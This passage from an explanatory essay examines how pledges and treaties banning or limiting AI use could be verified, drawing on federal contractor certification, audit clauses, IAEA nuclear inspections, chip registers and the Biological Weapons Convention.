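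The risk that someone will break a no-AI pledge grows quickly with the number of people involved. Suppose an advertising campaign employs 40 people across the brand, the agency and their freelancers, and each has a 5% chance of secretly using a banned tool. If they act independently, the chance that nobody uses one is 0.95^40, or about 13%. The brand's promise would probably be false, even though, on average, 38 of the 40 people would have kept it.

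Company software can detect visits to chatbots on office computers, but not on an employee's own phone. A company can vouch for its own accounts and equipment with some confidence, but it can hardly vouch for its staff's private devices. In an honest pledge, the company would therefore state that it has banned AI tools, checks its own systems and corrects any breaches it finds.

### Certificates from government contractors

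American procurement law already makes companies certify that they do not use certain products. Section 889 of a 2018 defence law bars federal agencies from buying telecommunications equipment from Huawei, ZTE and several other Chinese companies. Since August 2020, it has also barred agencies from contracting with any company that uses such equipment as a substantial or essential part of its systems, even if that use is unrelated to the contract.

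A company that wants a federal contract must state whether it uses banned equipment, after making a "reasonable inquiry". The purchasing rules define this as an inquiry designed to uncover information the company already has about who made its equipment, and they explicitly do not require an internal or outside audit. A contractor can therefore search its purchase records and sign without physically inspecting its equipment. If it finds banned equipment while carrying out the contract, it normally has one business day to report it.

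This standard makes the certificate affordable for small firms, and it works reasonably well for routers, which carry a manufacturer's name and appear in purchase records. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false statement to obtain federal money can owe three times the government's losses, and "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. An executive who avoids looking at the purchase records can therefore still be liable, but one who checks them and finds nothing is probably safe, even if the equipment is there.

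Congress may soon consider something similar for AI. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese AI models from federal contract work, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. These models can be downloaded free and built into other products, so a purchase record may not mention them. The report names the maker of Cursor, a popular programming tool, among the American companies that have adopted such models. If a contractor's programmers use a tool like this, the invoice might name only an American supplier.

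A reasonable inquiry for AI would therefore require asking software suppliers which models their products use, and asking again when the products change. A supplier can replace a model overnight without the customer noticing, whereas a router stays the same until someone replaces it. The conflict minerals rule requires this kind of questioning, but many suppliers never replied. A buyer of AI software has more leverage if it can refuse to renew a subscription until the supplier answers.

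A general no-AI certificate would be harder to support or sign honestly than either of these, because it would cover every model and every employee. But if Congress copied the section 889 wording, a contractor could truthfully state that its records showed no AI use while half of its staff used chatbots on their phones.

### Clauses that make a pledge auditable

The contract can reduce most of these weaknesses. The table shows how a brand and its advertising agency could turn "we will not use AI" into terms an auditor could check.

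| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Scope | No generative model will create or alter a person's face or body in any picture delivered under this contract. Spelling checkers are allowed. |
| Logs | The agency will keep original camera files, layered editing files and records of its software accounts for three years. |
| Access | An auditor whom the brand selects may examine any campaign with two days' notice and interview staff alone. |
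| Suppliers | Freelancers and retouchers must accept the same terms, including the audit. |
| Whistleblowers | Anyone who works on a campaign may report a breach to the auditor, whatever their confidentiality agreement says. |
| Remedy | The agency will replace the picture, repay its fee and pay a fixed sum for each concealed breach. |

The contract term on auditor access matters most when the parties distrust each other, and it should specify what the auditor may reveal. For an employer under Local Law 144, the auditor would need to see how much weight managers gave the software's score, which the employer would otherwise have no reason to record. The auditor's fee should not depend on a favourable result, for the reasons shown in the Gujarat experiment.

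Whistleblowers can reveal uses that never reach a company log. If five people know about a breach and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 41%. In federal contracting, American law allows a person who exposes a false claim to receive 15 to 30% of the money the government recovers. A private contract could offer a smaller reward. Neither reward would expose a designer who uses a chatbot alone at home and tells nobody.

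As with false book registrations, the fixed sum in the remedy has to be larger if the other terms are less likely to expose a breach. A large penalty would be unfair for a freelancer's unnoticed mistake, so the contract should reserve it for concealment and require only a correction when the agency reports the breach itself. Otherwise, an agency that discovers a breach has a strong reason to hide it.

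## Treaties that restrict the use of AI

Treaty inspectors get only the access that governments have agreed to. A brand can sue an advertising agency that refuses an audit, but no court can force a government to open a military base. Nuclear inspectors have worked under this limit for more than fifty years. They check a negative claim, that a country is hiding no nuclear material, and their record is the best guide to what inspectors could do about AI.

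### Where three possible restrictions stand

A treaty could keep AI out of a particular decision, above all the decision to launch nuclear weapons. It could also ban weapons that select and attack targets without human control, or forbid training or running models beyond a set scale.

No treaty restricts the use of AI in nuclear launch decisions, but the United States and China have made a political statement on the subject. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in November 2024, according to The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)). The statement doesn't define control or provide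 any way to check compliance.

The United Nations then took up the principle, with less support from the countries that matter most. On 1 December 2025, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a non-binding text that demands human control and oversight. According to the United Nations, 118 countries voted in favour, 9 voted against and 44 abstained. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. Mennesson and Harjani point out in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) that all the nuclear-weapon states opposed it or abstained, so China must have abstained. Before President Trump met Xi in May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggested that they reaffirm the 2024 statement. After the summit, China announced a dialogue on AI but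 gave no date. The United States had issued no similar statement when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

Talks on autonomous weapons have gone further. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In September 2026, its expert group agreed on elements for an instrument but did not settle whether the instrument would be binding (United Nations). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported negotiating a binding text or were open to it, while the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

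The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a significant step forward, in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler (2026)). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate (ICRC (2026)). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding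 agreement by the end of 2026, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

No treaty limits the scale of AI models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission and manage the risks, but does not have to stop. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues propose a stricter rule that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations.

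### How nuclear inspectors check a declaration

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. The members that make this promise must declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects it. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out.

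To check correctness, inspectors count and weigh what the state has declared, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. They also do a mass balance, much like an organic inspector's:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should have 520 kg left, but it has 512 kg, so 8 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so it would want an explanation.

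The method works less well as plants get bigger. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors at such a plant have to rely more on cameras, seals and continuous monitoring.

Completeness is harder to verify because inspectors have no record of what a state left out of its declaration. They can sometimes detect an omission by analysing the material that was declared. In 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. When the IAEA analysed samples, the mixture of isotopes indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. The Agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused.

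### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Until 1991, the IAEA mostly checked whether states' declarations were correct. Its inspectors went to Iraq's main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year and examined the declared reactor fuel, which was in order. They didn't go into the neighbouring buildings, where Iraq was doing undeclared work towards a bomb.

The programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers. In June 1991, an inspection team photographed trucks carrying away large magnets for enriching uranium while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq had spent billions of dollars on several ways of making bomb material, and the regular inspections had found none of them. In the earlier formula for process records, d = c × r, r was high because the inspectors were good at recognising violations where they looked, but c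 was low because almost none of the violations were there.

The IAEA responded by widening the search. It began to collect dust on cotton swabs, since enrichment leaves microscopic particles that are very hard to clean up. In 1997, its board approved a model Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that more than 140 states now have in force. These states must also declare uranium mines, related research, the manufacture of key equipment such as centrifuge parts, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already visiting. The IAEA compares all this information with satellite pictures, trade records and scientific publications, and asks about anything that doesn't fit.

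If a state has a Protocol in force and the Agency finds no sign that it diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities, the Agency can draw the "broader conclusion" that all of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. This is a judgement of probability based on a wide search, which the Agency repeats every year. In recent years it has drawn the broader conclusion for more than 70 states. For states without a Protocol, its conclusion covers only the declared material. No state is publicly known to have been building a bomb while it held the broader conclusion, though most of those states probably never wanted one.

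The new methods soon produced results. In 2003, inspectors found particles of enriched uranium in a Tehran workshop, even though Iran had renovated it before letting them take swabs. Iran blamed contaminated imported parts, and later analysis largely supported this for the most highly enriched particles. But Iran also admitted that it had secretly tested centrifuges there. In 2004, after its own Protocol came into force, South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched a tiny amount of uranium without declaring it.

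### A human decision to launch

Very little of this would help inspectors verify that a human controls the decision to launch nuclear weapons. A state could declare its launch procedure and demonstrate it, with two officers turning two keys, and inspectors might confirm that the keys at one missile base work as described. But they could not tell how the order reaches the base or whether a second route bypasses the officers. To find out, they would have to map the command system, and no nuclear power would let a rival do that.

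The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was a second way to authorize a nuclear launch, meant to work even if a nuclear attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with Moscow, it passed the authority to launch to a small crew in a bunker. Western analysts did not describe it publicly until the early 1990s. Because humans were still involved in the decision, Perimeter might have complied with the 2024 statement.

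AI can also influence a launch decision without making it. Suppose a model analyses radar data and warns of an attack, and a president who has six minutes to respond orders a launch. A human made the decision, so a rule that only bans AI from making it would not apply. A broader rule against AI in early warning would cover this case, but verifying compliance would require inspectors to examine some of the most secret software a state owns.

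One good reason to expect states to comply anyway is that neither side gains much from cheating. Leaders rarely want to give up control over their own weapons, and an automatic launch system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. There is therefore little reason to build one in secret, though the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret for years. This makes a promise that nobody can check worth more here than it would be for a limit on the size of models.

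### Sealed records of attacks

Verifying a rule on autonomous weapons depends largely on whether the rule covers what a weapon can do or what it does. The expert group's December 2025 draft characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention (GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025)). An armed drone with a camera and a processor may fit that description with one version of its software but not the next.

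Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that even if a state let inspectors read a weapon's code, it could change the code after they left. An inspector could approve 5,000 drones, and an update could make them all autonomous the next day. Inspectors could come back and compare the installed software with an approved copy, but the state would have to trust them with the code, and they would have to trust that they were seeing everything in the drone's memory.

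The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann had proposed a way around this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). The state would keep evidence that a person decided on each attack, instead of proving that a weapon can't act alone. The record would include what the operator saw and did. The state would keep the record secret but give a treaty organisation a hash of it, the short code described earlier. If the organisation later asked about a particular attack, the state would hand over the record, and the organisation could use the hash to check whether anyone had changed it.

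This replaces a negative claim with a positive one, and it mostly answers the objection about software. A software update the day before an attack doesn't matter if there is a record of a human decision for every attack. The organisation could also check a random sample of records. If 2% of the recorded attacks lacked a proper human decision, a sample of 149 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such attack, by the sampling formula given earlier.

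A dishonest state would not record such attacks, so the organisation would also need to check that the records are complete, and it could borrow the mass balance to do so. Suppose a state starts the year with 5,000 attack drones, acquires 8,000 and has 4,000 left. It has used or lost 9,000. If it can produce records for 7,500 attacks with one drone each, the other 1,500 drones need another explanation. That gap would be suspicious in peacetime, but in a war, crashes and jamming could easily account for it, and no army would publish its stocks while fighting.

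A record can also be false from the start, like the signed pictures from the faulty Nikon camera. Faking a convincing video of an operator at a console now takes very little effort, unlike in 2013. If the state must submit each hash within minutes, it has less time to invent a record, but software could invent one during the attack. Even a genuine record may show only that a person pressed a button. An operator who approves 90 targets in an hour has 40 seconds for each, and states would have to agree on whether that counts as the "context appropriate human judgment and control" in the Geneva draft.

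The proposal has one large gap even if every record is accurate. A state could keep humans in charge for years, and its records would show full compliance, while it had autonomous software ready for the first day of a war.

### Limits on computing

Limits on the scale of models are the easiest of the three to check, because training a very large model takes equipment that is hard to hide. Developers measure scale by the number of arithmetic operations. For most language models, the number needed for training is roughly

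C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 1.7 trillion tokens needs about 10^24 operations.

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 29,000 of these chips for 100 days. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as 30,000 American homes. A run of 10^24 operations, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, would need about 290 chips over the same period and draw 0.4 megawatts, about what a large office building might use. Either run would take less power on newer chips.

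Inspectors could start with the chips. A single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced ones, so its factories could serve as points of control, much as smelters do for minerals. A treaty organisation could register each chip as it left the factory and later check that it was where its owner said. But *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is nearly five times the number needed for the larger run in the example. A register would also miss chips sold before it began and chips made in a factory that a state built in secret.

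Monitoring power use is one way to check the register. Satellites can spot new substations and cooling equipment, and infrared sensors can pick up waste heat. Such monitoring would probably reveal a secret 40-megawatt site unless it was hidden among other heavy industry, but hardly ever a 0.4-megawatt one. It also can't distinguish a forbidden job from a permitted one, because the chips draw about the same power for both.

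Inspectors inside a data centre can count chips, read serial numbers and examine the cables. Training a large model usually requires very fast connections between chips, so a treaty could allow only slow links between small groups of them. Inspectors could easily check this, but the operator could change the cables after the visit. Developers are also getting better at training over slower connections.

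In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested a way to check what chips had been used for. Each chip would occasionally store a hash of the model it was working on. The owner would keep records of every large training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would then take a random sample of chips, read the hashes and ask the owner to match each one to a declared run. To make sure the records were genuine, the inspectors would repeat short stretches of the training and see whether they got the same result.

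If a forbidden run used 29,000 of a company's 100,000 chips, a sample of nine would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the run used 290 chips, inspectors would have to sample more than 1,000 for the same chance. The method assumes that the chips store accurate hashes, which requires secure hardware, and that inspectors know about all the chips.

Inspectors could also do a mass balance for computing by checking that a data centre's declared jobs and idle time add up to its total capacity. At the speed used above, 100,000 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10^27 operations in a year. As at a large plutonium plant, a small percentage error in the accounts could hide a significant amount. If the accounts are accurate to within 5%, about 6 × 10^25 operations could go missing unnoticed, which is too few for one run of 10^26 but enough for about 60 runs of 10^24.

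In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues combine several of these ideas into six largely independent layers of verification: security features built into the chips, two kinds of separate monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. They conclude that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but that some of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it. Their analysis covers only work that uses thousands of advanced chips, which would exclude the run on 290 chips.

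| Check | Violations it would miss |
|---|---|
| Chip register | Training on smuggled, older or secretly made chips |
| Power use and satellite pictures | Small sites, and forbidden work at a declared site |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared sites, and changes after the visit |
| Workload records | Anything on chips that keep no records, and training disguised as permitted work |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Projects with a small, loyal or frightened staff |

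The layers cover one another's gaps fairly well for a run that needs tens of thousands of chips. But the first four could all fail for a small run on smuggled chips, so counting them as four independent checks would give false confidence.

Disguised training is a particular worry because training has become harder to distinguish from running a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and learns from the better ones, so most of the computing looks like ordinary use. A rule against running large models would be even harder to verify, because a state that already had a copy of one could run it on far fewer chips than were needed to train it.

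Any fixed limit also becomes easier to get around over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in about four and a half years. Treaty members would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring it closer to the range that inspectors can't see.

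### What inspection gives away

Even governments that comply with a treaty can have reasons to resist inspection. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the access needed to confirm compliance often also reveals weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. A state that lets inspectors into its data centres reveals where to aim missiles, and perhaps also how its best models work. A treaty therefore has to give inspectors enough access for the other side to trust the result, but not so much that the host refuses to sign.

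The fear has some basis. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. The reports gave every country that later faced an inspection a credible excuse for refusing access.

Technical methods can ease the problem. Researchers studying how to verify the dismantling of nuclear warheads have built devices that measure a warhead's radiation and show only a green or red light. Inspectors learn whether the warhead matches the declaration without seeing its design. A sealed computer could similarly repeat part of an AI training run and report only whether the result matched. Each side would suspect the other of tampering with the computer, so they would have to build it together, or build several and let the inspectors choose one to take apart.

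Verification is more promising for commercial data centres than for military ones. Anthropic could not see what its military customers typed into its model on classified systems, and a foreign inspector would get less access than a supplier. A treaty could exempt military data centres, but then a state could carry out forbidden training in them.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Some governments and researchers would accept a treaty without verification. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which nearly 190 states have joined, shows the risk of doing so. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

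The Soviet Union signed the Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes the programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role in the outbreak in 1992. An American-led team then showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day.

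The Soviet violation lasted for nearly two decades, and a defector did more to expose it than any procedure in the treaty. Without inspections, members that complied couldn't prove it, and some Soviet officials assumed that the United States was cheating too.

States negotiated inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 to 2001. The United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk without catching cheats. Legitimate and forbidden work in biology use much the same equipment, which supports the American objection. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe find more generally that arms control is hardest where military and civilian uses of a technology look alike and the technology is widespread, because inspectors then need a lot of access and learn little from it. By that reasoning, restrictions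 on AI software are among the hardest to verify.

Shavit and Baker et al. are more optimistic, mainly because they look at chips and electricity instead of software. The two positions are compatible, since inspectors could be able to find 29,000 chips yet never be able to establish what software is in a drone.

Supporters of a treaty without inspectors can point to a better precedent than the Biological Weapons Convention. In *Precedent for Preemption* (2015), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic offer the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a model for autonomous weapons. The ban is part of the same convention under which the Geneva talks are held. It has no inspectors, yet no army is known to have used such lasers widely. Verification doesn't guarantee compliance. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals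 under international supervision, but investigators concluded in 2020 that its air force had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017.

Whether a treaty without verification is acceptable depends largely on how much an honest state would lose if another state cheated. Blinding lasers were never likely to decide a war, so the risk was small. A secret automatic launch system would endanger everyone, including its owner, but would give the owner little advantage. Autonomous weapons and very large models might give a cheat a decisive lead, and the Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention for a much more doubtful advantage. An unverified treaty on these could still be useful because officials who object to a secret programme could appeal to it, but a cautious government would keep preparing for the other side to break it.

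### What carries over from farms and smelters

Mass balance can be applied to states in almost the same way as to farms. It works for plutonium and could work for computing, as long as the margin of error is smaller than the smallest violation that matters. A 15% margin lets an organic farmer sell some conventional corn as organic, but even a 1% margin at a plutonium plant could hide enough plutonium for ten bombs.

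Points of control can also work for AI treaties, but parties can get around them, as armed groups in Congo did when they turned to gold. A militia can't build a smelter to avoid an audit, but a large state can spend ten years building its own chip factories. A treaty that relies on TSMC may therefore work well at first but become less effective each year.

Nuclear inspection also offers a parallel to the Gujarat experiment. A state doesn't hire or directly pay the inspectors who visit it, because the IAEA's members fund the agency jointly. But it can refuse individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the IAEA's most experienced ones. An AI treaty could limit such refusals, for example by allowing each state only a few a year.

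Rivals are at least as useful for detecting treaty violations as they were in the Randy Constant case, where a competitor noticed too much cheap grain. An Iranian opposition group revealed the secret enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and American satellite pictures helped direct the IAEA to the suspected waste sites in North Korea. States already spend far more on watching one another than any treaty organisation could, and inspectors can ask a government to explain what a rival claims to have seen. A tip can justify an inspection, but it isn't enough to establish a violation because the rival may be lying or mistaken.

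Surprise visits are possible only while the inspected party keeps consenting to them. An organic farmer who turns an inspector away loses the certificate and the higher price that comes with it. But when Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021, nuclear inspectors lost much of their access while other governments argued about what to do.

Punishment is the hardest part of organic certification to reproduce in a treaty. USDA can suspend a farm's certification, and a federal court sentenced Constant to more than ten years in prison. The IAEA can only report a violation to the Security Council, where five states have a veto, and a member can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006.
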